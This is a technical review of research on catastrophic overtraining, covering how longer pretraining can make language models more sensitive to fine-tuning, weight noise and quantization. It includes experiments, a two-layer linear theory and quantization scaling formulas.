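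After instruction tuning, the new-task score came from AlpacaEval, in which a stronger language model compares two models' answers to the same instruction. Models this small almost never beat the usual opponent, GPT-4, so the team used another fine-tuned model of the same design instead, with Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the judge. A score of 47% means that the judge preferred the tested model's answer 47% of the time, and the opponent's own score is 50% by definition. For LLaVA, the new-task score was an average over five benchmarks of questions about images. The team measured old abilities with standard benchmarks such as ARC (school science questions), PIQA (everyday physical situations), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and HellaSwag.

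| Fine-tuning data | New task, 3T against 2.3T | Old abilities, 3T against 2.3T |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | Up to 3% lower | About 2% lower on ARC; also lower on PIQA and HellaSwag |
| TÜLU | Lower | Lower |
| LLaVA | Still improving | Lower on PIQA; more forgetting on ARC, HellaSwag and WinoGrande |

Before fine-tuning, the model improved on every benchmark throughout pretraining. After instruction tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did only about as well as the one at 1.5 trillion. The second half of pretraining, roughly 9 × 10^21 operations, therefore brought no net benefit to the instruction-tuned model.

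The LLaVA result is different because the late checkpoint had lost no plasticity. It learned to answer questions about images better than earlier checkpoints did, but it also forgot more. On most benchmarks it still scored higher than they did after fine-tuning, though by less than before. On PIQA it forgot enough to score lower, so only PIQA shows catastrophic overtraining in the strict sense.

An early workshop version of the paper called the effect "both fundamental and universal". The conference version's abstract drops that phrase, though the paper still conjectures that progressive sensitivity is universal. The caution is sensible because a 7B model in the same tests showed no decline up to 3 trillion pretraining tokens.

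### How much weight a drop of 2 to 3% can bear

Each result is an average over three fine-tuning runs, and the plots include error bars. These account for chance variation in fine-tuning but not in pretraining, because all six checkpoints come from a single pretraining run. Only the last checkpoint is past the peak, so the paper's figure of about 2.5 trillion tokens for the start of the decline is an interpolation between two checkpoints.

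That last checkpoint, from step 738,000, may also be slightly unusual. In Sun and Dredze's tests, it gained 2.6 points less than the almost identical final release on tasks the base model had not learned, a gap as large as the decline discussed here. Some of that gap may be noise from fine-tuning, but if two nearly identical checkpoints can differ this much, one checkpoint is weak evidence of a trend. The fall across several benchmarks also adds less evidence than it might seem, because all the comparisons use the same two sets of pretrained weights.

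The benchmarks also add sampling error, because each has a limited number of questions. A win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points if it is measured on the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval's standard set, and about 0.35 points if it is measured on 20,000, the number Springer and colleagues give. The harder part of ARC has 1,172 questions, so a 2-point difference is about 23 questions. The error in comparing two checkpoints is smaller than these figures suggest, because both answer the same questions, but repeating the fine-tuning does not remove it.

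The team also used AlpacaEval both to choose the learning rate and to report the result. The best of seven noisy scores is usually a little too high. This should raise every checkpoint's score by a similar amount, so it probably did not cause the decline, but it makes the size of the decline less certain.

Other teams' results make the decline more believable. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints on Anthropic-HH and TÜLU, with three runs per setting and three learning rates. With ordinary fine-tuning, performance again fell as pretraining lengthened. Kim and colleagues' benchmark averages also fell between 1.5 and 3.1 trillion tokens, although their training data was quite different.

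So it is fairly safe to say that late OLMo-1B checkpoints give worse fine-tuned models under common settings. But all these replications use the same pretraining run, so they cannot show whether a second OLMo-1B that differed only in its random seed would decline at the same point or at all. They also don't establish whether the extra tokens or the lower learning rate caused the decline. Later work, including *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026), examines that question.

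### Adding random noise to the weights

For a cleaner test, Springer and colleagues used their small models, each with its own completed learning-rate decay. The models covered three sizes (15, 30 and 90 million parameters) and six token counts, doubling from 4 to 128 billion. Most of the published results are for the 30M model.

The first experiment involved no fine-tuning. The team added a random number to every weight and measured how much worse the model became at predicting C4 text:

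θ̃ = θ + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, γ²Σ)

Here θ is the list of pretrained weights and ε is the noise, which averages zero. Σ describes how widely each weight varied at initialization. Layers with larger initial weights therefore receive more noise, and a given γ means the same amount of noise regardless of the number of pretraining tokens. The team used values of γ from 0.0025 to 0.04.

For every value of γ, the damage grew with each increase in pretraining tokens. This is the simplest case of progressive sensitivity. The noise is unrelated to any task, so a conflict between the pretraining text and a fine-tuning dataset cannot explain the result.

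Whether the longer-trained model ends up worse depends on the sum of two terms:

loss after noise = base loss + damage

Early in pretraining, the base loss falls faster than the damage from fine-tuning grows, so their sum falls. Later, the base model improves more slowly while the damage keeps growing, and the sum starts to rise. Plotted against token count, the sum is a U-shaped curve whose lowest point is the inflection point.

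The table below illustrates this with partly invented numbers. The base losses come from the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues for a 30M-parameter model. The damage figures are invented. In them, small noise raises the loss by 0.05 at 4 billion tokens, this increase grows by a quarter each time the tokens double, and damage grows with the square of the noise.

| Pretraining tokens | No noise | Small noise | Twice the noise | Three times the noise |
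|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 3.70 | 3.75 | 3.90 | 4.15 |
| 8B | 3.55 | 3.61 | 3.80 | **4.11** |
| 16B | 3.43 | 3.50 | 3.74 | 4.13 |
| 32B | 3.33 | 3.42 | **3.72** | 4.20 |
| 64B | 3.24 | 3.37 | 3.73 | 4.34 |
| 128B | 3.17 | 3.33 | 3.79 | 4.55 |

With small noise, longer pretraining helps throughout. With twice the noise, the model trained on 32 billion tokens is best, and with three times the noise, the model trained on 8 billion is best. In Springer and colleagues' measurements, stronger noise also moved the inflection point to a lower token count. How much pretraining is too much therefore depends on how strongly a developer intends to change the model afterwards.

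The noise has a fixed absolute size, so if weights grow or shrink as pretraining lengthens, the noise becomes smaller or larger relative to them. Part of the measured sensitivity could therefore reflect a change in the scale of the weights rather than in how delicately the network's computations depend on them.

### Sensitivity and curvature

For very small changes, sensitivity is the same thing as sharpness. Suppose the loss near the pretrained weights is a quadratic function, with its curvature given by the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives. If λ is the size of the noise, its average effect is

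average rise in loss = ½ λ² Tr(H)

where Tr(H), the trace, is the sum of the curvatures along all the weights. The slope of the loss has no effect on average, because the noise is as likely to push a weight up as down. A model in a sharper region then suffers more from the same noise, in exact proportion to this sum.

Springer and colleagues tested how far this explanation holds, using the models trained on 32, 64 and 128 billion tokens. They moved the weights along one random direction by increasing amounts and compared the actual loss with the loss the Hessian predicts. The prediction was accurate for small movements but much too low for large ones. They repeated the test along the straight line from a pretrained model's weights to its weights after fine-tuning on news articles, and the prediction was again too low well before the end of the line.

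Fine-tuning can therefore do more damage than you would predict from the curvature at the starting point. The rule ΔL ≈ ½ s d², which estimates forgetting from the sensitivity s and the distance d that the weights move, is reasonable for gentle fine-tuning but probably understates the forgetting after a large change.

### Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate

Fine-tuning moves weights in directions that help with a task, so it might do less harm than noise of the same size. To apply a comparable amount of fine-tuning to every model, the team kept the learning rate fixed while varying the number of pretraining tokens.

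This works only if the same learning rate moves early and late models about equally far. Springer and colleagues checked by measuring the straight-line distance between the weights before and after fine-tuning. In the 30M models, this distance was roughly proportional to the learning rate and hardly depended on the amount of pretraining. Their optimizer, AdamW, helps explain this because it rescales each gradient by its recent typical size, so the length of each step depends mostly on the learning rate. If the same holds for OLMo-1B, Kim and colleagues' late checkpoints forgot more because they were more sensitive to changes in their weights, not because their weights moved further.

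The team fine-tuned on ten datasets, trying 27 learning rates from 0.000004 to 0.006. The main results cover six datasets. Two test how well the model predicts new text: GSM8K (school mathematics problems with solutions) and StarCoder-Python (code). A low perplexity on GSM8K means the model predicts such solutions well, not that it can solve the problems. The other four require the model to choose an answer: SIQA (social situations), MR (whether a film review is positive), RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) and TREC (what kind of answer a question asks for).

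At each learning rate, forgetting grew with the token count, just as the damage from noise had. Higher rates caused more forgetting, and at high enough rates the C4 perplexity after fine-tuning followed the same U-shaped curve. The inflection point again came at a lower token count as the rate increased.

Higher learning rates improved performance on the new task up to a point, since the model has to change to learn. But at a fixed high rate, the curve for the new task was sometimes U-shaped too, so the model with the longest pretraining did worse on it than some models with less. This is probably because the new task also depends on abilities from pretraining, and damage to those can outweigh what the model learns from fine-tuning.

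The plots include only learning rates at which C4 "perplexity" stayed below 6 for every token count. The 6 makes sense only as a loss, because a 30M model trained on 128 billion tokens should have a loss of about 3.2 and a perplexity of about 24. A loss of 6 is a perplexity of about 400, so models in the most extreme runs may have lost much of their ability to predict ordinary text. The highest rate that met the limit varied widely between tasks, from 0.003 for Python code down to 0.0001 or less for MR, RTE and TREC, so the same learning rate can do much more damage on some datasets than on others.

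### When each model gets its best learning rate

In practice, developers tune the learning rate. If a late checkpoint can learn the task at a lower rate than an early one, its weights change less, which may offset its greater sensitivity. Springer and colleagues therefore chose, for each model and dataset, the rate that performed best on held-out examples of the new task. They then tested whether extra pretraining still did harm, averaging over three fine-tuning runs.

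| Dataset | New task eventually got worse | C4 perplexity eventually got worse |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | Yes | Yes |
| TREC | Yes | No |
| GSM8K | No | Yes |
| StarCoder-Python | No | Yes |
| MR | No | Yes |
| SIQA | No | No |

For GSM8K, StarCoder-Python and MR, the longest-trained models learned the new task as well as any others, but ended with worse general language ability. A lower learning rate could have protected that ability, but with somewhat worse performance on the new task. Whether longer pretraining was harmful in these cases depends partly on what the developer wants. For example, a developer who needs only a Python model would still choose the longest-trained one.

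The declines on RTE and TREC are more serious. The team had already picked the best learning rate for the new task, so no other rate they tried could have prevented these declines. The model had lost plasticity as well as become more sensitive. The loss of plasticity is the less certain finding, because it appears in only two of the six datasets. RTE also has only about 2,500 training examples, and results on sets that small vary considerably from run to run.

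Springer and colleagues explain the differences between datasets by how the best learning rate changes as pretraining lengthens, and they distinguish three cases. A rough calculation illustrates them. If the distance the weights move is proportional to the learning rate η, and damage grows with the square of that distance, then damage is proportional to s × η², where s is the model's sensitivity. Suppose a late model is four times as sensitive as an early one.

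| Best learning rate for the late model | Damage compared with the early model | Expected effect of longer pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| The same (constant) | 4 × 1² = 4 | New task and old abilities both get worse |
| A quarter lower (slowly falling) | 4 × 0.75² = 2.25 | New task improves, old abilities get worse |
| Two thirds lower (quickly falling) | 4 × 0.33² = 0.44 | Both improve |

In this example, the learning rate must halve to keep the damage constant. A slightly smaller reduction would still avoid catastrophic overtraining, because the model pretrained for longer starts with a lower loss. How far the rate can fall depends on the task. A model that already has most of what a task requires can learn it with small steps, but an unfamiliar task may require a large change no matter how sensitive the model has become.

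The three cases are a useful way to think about the results, but the paper illustrates them with hypothetical curves, and they do not cover all the data. With TREC as the fine-tuning task, performance got worse on the new task but not on C4, a combination none of the cases allows. Either something other than sensitivity reduced the model's ability to learn TREC, or the decline is noise.

The team also tried fine-tuning with batch sizes of 32 and 256 instead of 64, and with a constant learning rate instead of a cosine schedule, and repeated everything with the 15M and 90M models. They did not test LoRA, which caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning in Zhang and colleagues' tests and so might move the inflection point to a higher token count. They also did not vary the pretraining optimizer, the pretraining text or the training objective, and named all three as questions for later work.

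### A gradual start to fine-tuning

Patil and colleagues suspected that part of the problem lies in how abruptly fine-tuning begins. Normally, a model trains on general text until the last step of pretraining and on nothing but the new data from the next step onward. They replaced this switch with a mixture of the two losses:

J = (1 − α) J_pretraining + α J_new

α starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1 over a set number of fine-tuning steps, after which training continues on the new data alone. The paper calls this loss smoothing and compares it with ordinary fine-tuning and with constant replay, which mixes in a fixed share of pretraining text throughout.

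With smoothing, OLMo-1B's performance held steady or rose as pretraining lengthened, instead of falling, and the best TÜLU result overall came from the last checkpoint. Constant replay also reduced the decline. When Patil and colleagues chose the learning rate to suit the new task, both methods matched ordinary fine-tuning on that task and lost less from long pretraining. When they chose it to suit general benchmarks, both methods did at least as well as ordinary fine-tuning on those benchmarks.

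If longer pretraining had destroyed the mechanisms that fine-tuning needs, a gentler start could not have made the last checkpoint the best one. The result fits better with mechanisms that are intact but easy to disrupt. The late checkpoint may be just as sensitive under smoothing, while the pretraining text keeps its weights from changing in the most harmful ways.

Why smoothing works is less clear. In a small image experiment, raising the learning rate gradually from zero worked about as well as smoothing when the task rearranged the pixels, but did little when the task changed the labels. The team reports no such comparison for OLMo-1B. They also tried only three learning rates, from 0.00001 to 0.0001, so a finer search might have narrowed the gap between ordinary fine-tuning and smoothing.

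### Reinforcement learning

All the results so far come from supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce answers that someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. Springer and colleagues left this to future work. No one seems to have tried it on OLMo-1B's checkpoints at 2.3 and 3 trillion tokens, but two studies have applied it to checkpoints from shorter runs.

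Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a 1B-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and trained its checkpoints on mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions lowered the average score on six benchmarks unrelated to mathematics by 4 to 8 percentage points, whether the model saw one solution per problem or all of the available ones (about 23 on average). Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers left these scores almost unchanged. After only 4 billion pretraining tokens, it raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, though some runs on checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens brought no improvement.

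Reinforcement learning probably causes less forgetting because it trains the model on text it already tends to produce, so its outputs need to change less. If so, greater sensitivity should also matter less, because the training would do too little damage to outweigh the base model's improvement. But Bansal and colleagues' model reached only 50 tokens per parameter by the end of pretraining, whereas OLMo-1B's fine-tuned performance peaked at roughly 2,000. Their experiment therefore can't show whether a heavily overtrained model would stay as robust.

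In the same study, a 4B model trained on the same 50 billion tokens as the 1B model scored higher on competition mathematics both before and after reinforcement learning, but its gain from reinforcement learning was no larger. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics to the 1B model's pretraining substantially increased its gain. Because the extra tokens were closely related to the task, this is better evidence for choosing relevant text than for longer pretraining in general. The result would fit with mechanism reuse, since reinforcement learning can only reward correct reasoning that the model sometimes produces. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes a related limit on artificial tasks, where reinforcement learning did not help if it began too early in pretraining.

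In their chess experiments, Shen and colleagues found that a model's pretraining loss predicted its performance after a given amount of reinforcement learning. The rate at which rewards rose during that training also increased roughly in proportion to the number of pretraining tokens. Longer pretraining would never hurt if both patterns continued indefinitely, but the first does not hold for OLMo-1B after instruction tuning. Its checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens is the better base model but gives the worse fine-tuned one. Shen and colleagues' pretraining runs were too short to reach the range where that happened.

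## Why a two-layer linear model predicts the damage

The noise experiments show that a weight change of fixed size does more damage after longer pretraining, but they don't explain why. To find a reason, Springer and colleagues analyzed a two-layer linear network, which is simple enough to work through by hand. The network reproduces the U-shaped curve without any learning-rate decay. It also implies that longer pretraining always helps the new task, but longer pretraining did not always help OLMo-1B after instruction tuning.

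### Learning one feature at a time

The network has to learn a linear map A, a matrix with d rows and d columns that turns an input x into an output Ax. It multiplies the input by two matrices in turn, so its own output is W₁W₂x. For inputs with independent standard normal entries, the average squared error is

L = ‖W₁W₂ − A‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of W₁W₂ and those of A.

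Every such matrix has a singular value decomposition A = UΣVᵀ, where U and V only rotate or reflect, and Σ is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries, σ₁ to σ_d, are the singular values. The map therefore consists of d separate operations. Each one takes the part of the input along one direction, multiplies it by σᵢ, and outputs the result along another direction. Springer and colleagues call the singular values features. In this model, they correspond to the mechanisms in a language model.

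With two layers, the network stores each feature as the product of two weights. Suppose both weights start at the same tiny value, and call their product s. If training takes very small steps, s grows as

ds/dt = 4s(σ − s)

Growth is slow while s is near zero, speeds up, and stops when s reaches σ. Features with larger σ grow sooner. If s starts at one millionth, a feature with σ = 2 is half learned at time 1.8, one with σ = 1 at time 3.5, and one with σ = 0.2 at time 15.3. Saxe and colleagues (2018) and Gidel and colleagues (2019) had already shown that, with small enough starting weights, the network learns in stages. At stage n, it has learned the n largest features almost perfectly and the rest hardly at all. Springer and colleagues use n as their measure of pretraining length. Each new feature lowers the pretraining loss by σ², so the base model always improves, but by less each time.

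### What noise does

At stage n, each learned feature has a weight of √σ in both layers. Now add noise matrices Z₁ and Z₂, whose entries are independent and have mean zero and variance γ²:

(W₁ + Z₁)(W₂ + Z₂) = W₁W₂ + Z₁W₂ + W₁Z₂ + Z₁Z₂

The three noise terms average to zero and are uncorrelated, so their expected squared sizes simply add up. For Z₁W₂, the expected squared size is dγ² times the sum of the squared entries of W₂, which is σ₁ + … + σ_n. W₁Z₂ contributes the same amount, and Z₁Z₂ contributes d³γ⁴, whatever the network has learned. The expected loss after noise is therefore

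(σ²_{n+1} + … + σ²_d) + 2dγ²(σ₁ + … + σ_n) + d³γ⁴

Learning a feature σ removes σ² from the first bracket and adds 2dγ²σ to the second term. The net change is

(2dγ² − σ)σ

So a feature lowers the loss after noise only if σ is greater than 2dγ². The loss a feature removes is proportional to σ², but the loss it adds under noise is proportional to σ, so small features add more loss than they remove.

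In this example, d = 100 and γ = 0.05, so 2dγ² = 0.5. The five largest features are 2, 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and we treat the other 95 as negligible. The table leaves out the constant d³γ⁴, which would add 6.25 to every total.

| Latest feature learned | Loss before noise | Damage from noise | Total | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.56 | 0 | 5.56 | |
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.00 | 2.56 | −3.00 |
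| 1 | 0.56 | 1.50 | 2.06 | −0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 1.80 | **2.00** | −0.06 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 2.00 | 2.04 | +0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 2.10 | 2.10 | +0.06 |

The inflection point comes after the third feature. With half the noise, the threshold 2dγ² falls to 0.125 and all five features help. With γ = 0.08, it rises to 1.28 and only the first feature helps. Stronger noise also moved the inflection point earlier in the experiments. In this idealized calculation, an inflection point exists whenever 2dγ² exceeds the smallest singular value. The formal theorem requires 2dγ² to exceed twice that value, to allow for features that the network has learned only approximately.

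The loss rises only slightly after the inflection point. No single feature can add more than (dγ²)² to it, which is 0.0625 here, so a large rise would require many weak features. Language plausibly has many, given its long tail of rare facts and patterns, but this does not follow from the linear model.

The damage grows because the weights in each layer multiply the noise in the other, and learned features have larger weights. Sharpness grows for the same reason, since the trace of the Hessian is 4d(σ₁ + … + σ_n). The Hessian accounts for the middle term of the expected loss but not for d³γ⁴, so it underestimates the damage, as it did in the 30M models. In the linear network, however, it falls short by the same amount at every stage of pretraining.

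### What fine-tuning does

For fine-tuning, Springer and colleagues replace A with a second map that has the same U and V but different singular values. Let p be a feature's value in the pretraining task and f its value in the new one. The outcome depends on whether pretraining had already learned the feature:

- A feature that the network has not learned stays at zero. The gradient for its weight in one layer is proportional to its weight in the other, and both are zero.
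- A learned feature moves from p to f, independently of the others.

After fine-tuning, an unlearned feature adds p² to the pretraining loss and a learned one adds (f − p)². Having learned it therefore changes the final pretraining loss by

(f − p)² − p² = f(f − 2p)

This is positive only if f is more than twice p. Weakening a feature during fine-tuning, even to almost nothing, can at most undo what the network gained by learning it. The network does worse than if it had never learned the feature only when it overshoots.

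The next table uses the same five pretraining features and gives them fine-tuning values of 1.8, 1.3, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8.

| Features learned | Pretraining loss before fine-tuning | Pretraining loss after | New-task loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.56 | 5.56 | 7.38 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.60 | 4.14 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 2.45 |
| 3 | 0.20 | **0.49** | 1.45 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

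Forgetting, the difference between the second and third columns, grows by (f − p)² with each feature. This is the theorem on progressive sensitivity, which requires only that f and p differ, in either direction. For catastrophic overtraining, the two tasks must also be what Springer and colleagues call (α, r)-misaligned, meaning that f is greater than αp for every feature after the r-th. If α is large enough and nothing restrains fine-tuning, the final pretraining loss rises with every feature learned after the r-th. The algebra above gives a threshold of 2 for α, while the formal proof uses 4 to allow for random batches and imperfectly learned features.

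The paper calls this outcome inevitable, but that holds only if the new task relies on the weakest pretraining features more than twice as heavily as pretraining did. A chat format that rarely appears in web text could well meet this condition, while a task that resembles ordinary text need not. Nobody seems to have measured anything equivalent to p and f in a language model.

### Regularization and its cost

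Springer and colleagues then add a penalty to the fine-tuning loss, equal to λ times the squared distance between the current map W₁W₂ and the pretrained one. A learned feature now ends at a weighted average of its two values:

(f + λp) / (1 + λ)

The feature's error on the pretraining task shrinks to (f − p)/(1 + λ), so learning the feature does harm only if f exceeds (2 + λ)p. With λ = 1, the fourth feature in the example becomes worth learning, since 0.9 is less than 3 × 0.4. The fifth is still harmful, because 0.8 is more than 3 × 0.2. The inflection point therefore moves from three features to four. With all five learned, the final pretraining loss is 0.225 instead of 0.90, but the new-task loss is 0.225 instead of 0.

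In the general theorem too, a larger λ can delay the inflection point but always raises the loss on the new task. (The appendix states the order of the inflection points backwards, but its proof supports this version.) Other methods may handle this trade-off better. Hao et al. (2025), in *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, analyze a different linear setting, where averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights does so better than regularization.

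### More mechanisms, none of them weaker

In this model, fine-tuning can only reuse features learned in pretraining. If pretraining stops after the network has learned three features, fine-tuning can't learn the part of the new task that depends on the fourth and fifth. Each additional feature can help with the new task, but fine-tuning can also distort it.

Total forgetting grows with longer pretraining because the model has learned more features for fine-tuning to disturb, not because each feature becomes more fragile. After fine-tuning, the largest feature is exactly the same whether pretraining stopped just after learning it or went on to learn four more. If language models behaved this way, fine-tuning would harm old abilities no more in a late checkpoint than in an early one, and the extra damage would fall on whatever the model learned last. Researchers could test this by sorting abilities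 by when they appeared in pretraining and measuring how much of each survives fine-tuning.

Some existing results conflict with the linear model. Without regularization, its loss on the new task falls with every added feature, so it cannot produce a loss of plasticity. That fits the LLaVA results, but not the lower AlpacaEval scores after instruction tuning or the small models' decline on RTE and TREC. In the linear model, longer pretraining also never reduces forgetting, but it did in some of Jain and colleagues' letter-counting models.

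Several simplifications limit what the model can explain:

- The network is linear, and the two tasks share all their singular vectors. Fine-tuning can change how strong a feature is but not what it does.
- The network always has room for every feature. The number d is both its width and the size of the task, so the theory cannot show what happens when a developer adds parameters and leaves the task alone.
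- Pretraining has no learning-rate schedule. Damage can therefore grow without decay, but the model gives no way to compare the two causes. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* attributes the growing sensitivity of real models mainly to decay.
- Fine-tuning runs until each feature reaches its final value, which does not depend on the fine-tuning learning rate. In the experiments, that rate made a large difference.

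Even the rule that zero stays zero is an approximation, because real starting weights are small but not zero, and an unlearned feature will grow given enough steps. If f = 1, a feature that starts fine-tuning at one millionth takes about ten times as long to reach half its final value as one that starts at 0.2. The proofs exclude this growth by assuming starting weights that are tiny relative to the length of fine-tuning.

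### Theories that let fine-tuning learn something new

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, drop that assumption. They study diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own weights and features never mix. When the fine-tuning data is too scarce to determine a single solution, many fit it equally well, and training finds the one with the smallest total penalty. They derive the penalty for each feature from its pretrained value and the scale of the starting weights. Under their formula and default settings, the penalty for giving a feature a value of 1 is about 0.23 if it already had that value after pretraining, and about 2.95 if pretraining had not used it. Fine-tuning can still learn new features, but the penalty is about 13 times larger than for reusing old ones.

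The size of the starting weights controls how strong this preference is. Very large weights remove it, so pretraining no longer helps. Making the first layer's weights small relative to the second's helps the network pick out a few relevant features, but makes it rely less on what it has already learned. Anguita and colleagues prove that no setting can maximize both. When they varied the amount of pretraining data, the balance between the layers hardly mattered with little data but mattered more as the data increased, especially when the new task shared no features with the old one. The same long pretraining could therefore help or hinder a new task, depending on the starting balance between the layers. They measure only error on the new task, not forgetting.

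*Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) later analyzes the same kind of network, allowing for noisy data and mistakes in pretraining. If fine-tuning stops at the right time, it finds every feature the new task needs. The only wrong features it can end up with are ones that pretraining had already learned, so reusing pretrained features can also preserve errors.

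*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) relaxes a different assumption, that fine-tuning affects every learned feature. It proves that gradients do not change a specialized feature if the fine-tuning data does not vary along it, while fine-tuning overwrites features shared with that data. The theorem compares models that saw certain data early with models that did not, rather than shorter and longer pretraining runs. But it implies that extra pretraining need not add to the damage if the features it produces are separate from those in the fine-tuning data.

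### Theories that predict better or slower learning

Other recent theories concern only the new task, and they differ on whether more pretraining helps. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) includes a two-layer linear example in which pretraining on plentiful data consistently improves results. In that example, fine-tuning retrains only the output layer, so it cannot distort the pretrained features.

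Duranthon, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model*, come closer to a real language model. They pretrain a single attention layer, freeze it, and add a LoRA update of rank one. In the version without a softmax, the effect of pretraining on the new task reduces to one number, an effective noise level:

Δ_eff = Δ/2 + Q₀ − 2M + Q

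Δ is the noise in the data, Q₀ and Q measure the size of the true and the learned weights, and M measures how well the two align. Perfect pretraining makes Q and M equal to Q₀, which reduces the expression to Δ/2. Imperfect pretraining acts like extra noise in the fine-tuning data. In every case examined, including those with a softmax, better pretraining lowered either the error on the new task or the number of examples needed to reach a given error. But the theory describes only the end result of training, so it has no counterpart to training for too long.

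Nwemadji, Loureiro and Barbier (2026), in *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning*, follow the model's path during fine-tuning. Their target depends on the input through a single direction, and the model sees each fine-tuning example once. For several common activation functions, including the nonlinear ReLU and sigmoid, stronger pretraining gives LoRA a better starting point but can slow its progress. This is a loss of plasticity, which the model of Springer and colleagues cannot produce. The result also suggests that the two LoRA theories may be compatible, because a strongly pretrained model could reach a lower error but take longer to do so. A developer who fine-tunes for a fixed number of steps might see only the slower progress.

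## 2024 to 2026: whether more parameters offset more tokens

The two-layer model doesn't show what extra parameters do on their own, but experiments on language models can test this. The damage from a later modification might depend on the total number of pretraining tokens, on tokens per parameter, or on how low the pretraining loss has fallen. Developers would plan differently in each case. If the damage depends on total tokens, a 1B model and a 70B model trained on 10 trillion tokens each would be equally at risk, but if it depends on tokens per parameter, the 1B model would be at greater risk because it has 70 times as many.

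The most precise evidence comes from quantization, where researchers have fitted formulas that include both tokens and parameters.

### Two formulas for the damage from rounding

Pretrained models usually store each weight in 16 bits. Quantization rounds the weights to fewer bits, which saves memory and makes the model cheaper to run. Four bits allow 16 values and three bits allow only eight, so each bit removed makes the rounding coarser.

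Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, then rounded the finished weights. The loss rose by

δ = C · (D^0.507 / N^0.344) · e^(−P/0.591)

where P is the number of bits per weight and C is a constant. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) describes a similar experiment on Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, using 20 checkpoints of each size up to about 206 billion tokens. The fitted formula was

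δ = 0.017 · D^0.525 / (N^0.226 · P^5.50)

In both, damage rises with D and falls with N, but the exponent for tokens is larger.

| Change | Effect on damage, Kumar and colleagues | Effect on damage, Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the tokens | +42% | +44% |
| Twice the parameters | −21% | −15% |
| Twice both | +12% | +23% |

Suppose rounding raises a model's loss by 0.100. Under the first formula, the increase would be 0.142 with twice the tokens, 0.079 with twice the parameters, and 0.112 with twice as many of both. Canceling the effect of doubling the tokens would take 2.8 times the parameters under the first formula and 5 times under the second.

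The general pattern looks solid. Kumar and colleagues found it with two other rounding methods, and the Pythia results also held for other methods and a different test text. The constants are less certain, and Kumar and colleagues warn that theirs depend on the architecture and data. The learning rate also complicates the comparison, because Pythia's later checkpoints come from later in its learning-rate schedule. Kumar and colleagues saw the same trend when they replaced their cosine schedule with a linear one for the 30M model. But both schedules reduce the learning rate, and Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues (2025) later found that rounding error grows when the rate decays.

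### Neither total tokens nor the ratio is enough

In both formulas, adding parameters reduces the damage, but not enough to offset a proportional increase in tokens. Kumar and colleagues consider their two exponents close enough to treat the law as roughly a function of tokens per parameter, which is reasonable for models of similar size. But if tokens and parameters both increased a hundredfold, the damage would double by their formula and quadruple by the Pythia one.

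The Pythia study also predicts how many tokens it would take for 4-bit rounding to raise the loss by 0.2, an increase that lowers the probability of the right token by about a fifth.

| Model size | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1.4T | 1,440 |
| 7B | 4.5T | 640 |
| 70B | 17.3T | 250 |
| 405B | 48.5T | 120 |

The larger models tolerate more tokens in total but fewer per parameter. The individual figures may be far off, since they are large extrapolations from runs of at most 206 billion tokens.

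Pretraining loss is also a poor predictor of quantization damage. A 1B model trained on 1 trillion tokens and a 6B model trained on 100 billion have the same predicted loss before quantization. Kumar and colleagues' formula predicts about six times as much damage to the 1B model as to the 6B model, and the Pythia fit predicts five times as much.

Rounding can also produce catastrophic overtraining. At the highest token-to-parameter ratios that Kumar and colleagues tested, more pretraining raised the loss after rounding. The inflection point is where one more token adds as much damage as it removes from the pretraining loss. Using B and β for the constants in the token term B/D^β of their own loss formula, and γ_D and γ_N for the exponents of D and N in the damage formula, they derive

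D_crit = (β · B · N^γ_N · e^(P/0.591) / (γ_D · C))^(1/(γ_D + β))

With the fitted values, the inflection point D_crit grows as N^0.34, so doubling the parameters raises it by only about 27%, while each extra bit of precision multiplies it by about 5.4. At 8 bits, longer pretraining would do harm only after an unrealistic amount of text.

### How far rounding resembles fine-tuning

Rounding changes each weight by a limited amount. If a group of weights lies between −0.08 and 0.08, 16 evenly spaced values are about 0.011 apart, so rounding to the nearest one moves no weight by more than about 0.005. With eight values, the limit is about 0.011. Like the Gaussian noise that Springer and colleagues added, rounding tests how well a model's existing abilities survive changes to its weights.

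Rounding adapts to the range of the weights, so unlike the noise, it does not become relatively stronger if the weights shrink during pretraining. The correction is imperfect because a few unusually large weights can widen the range and make the rounding coarser for all the others.

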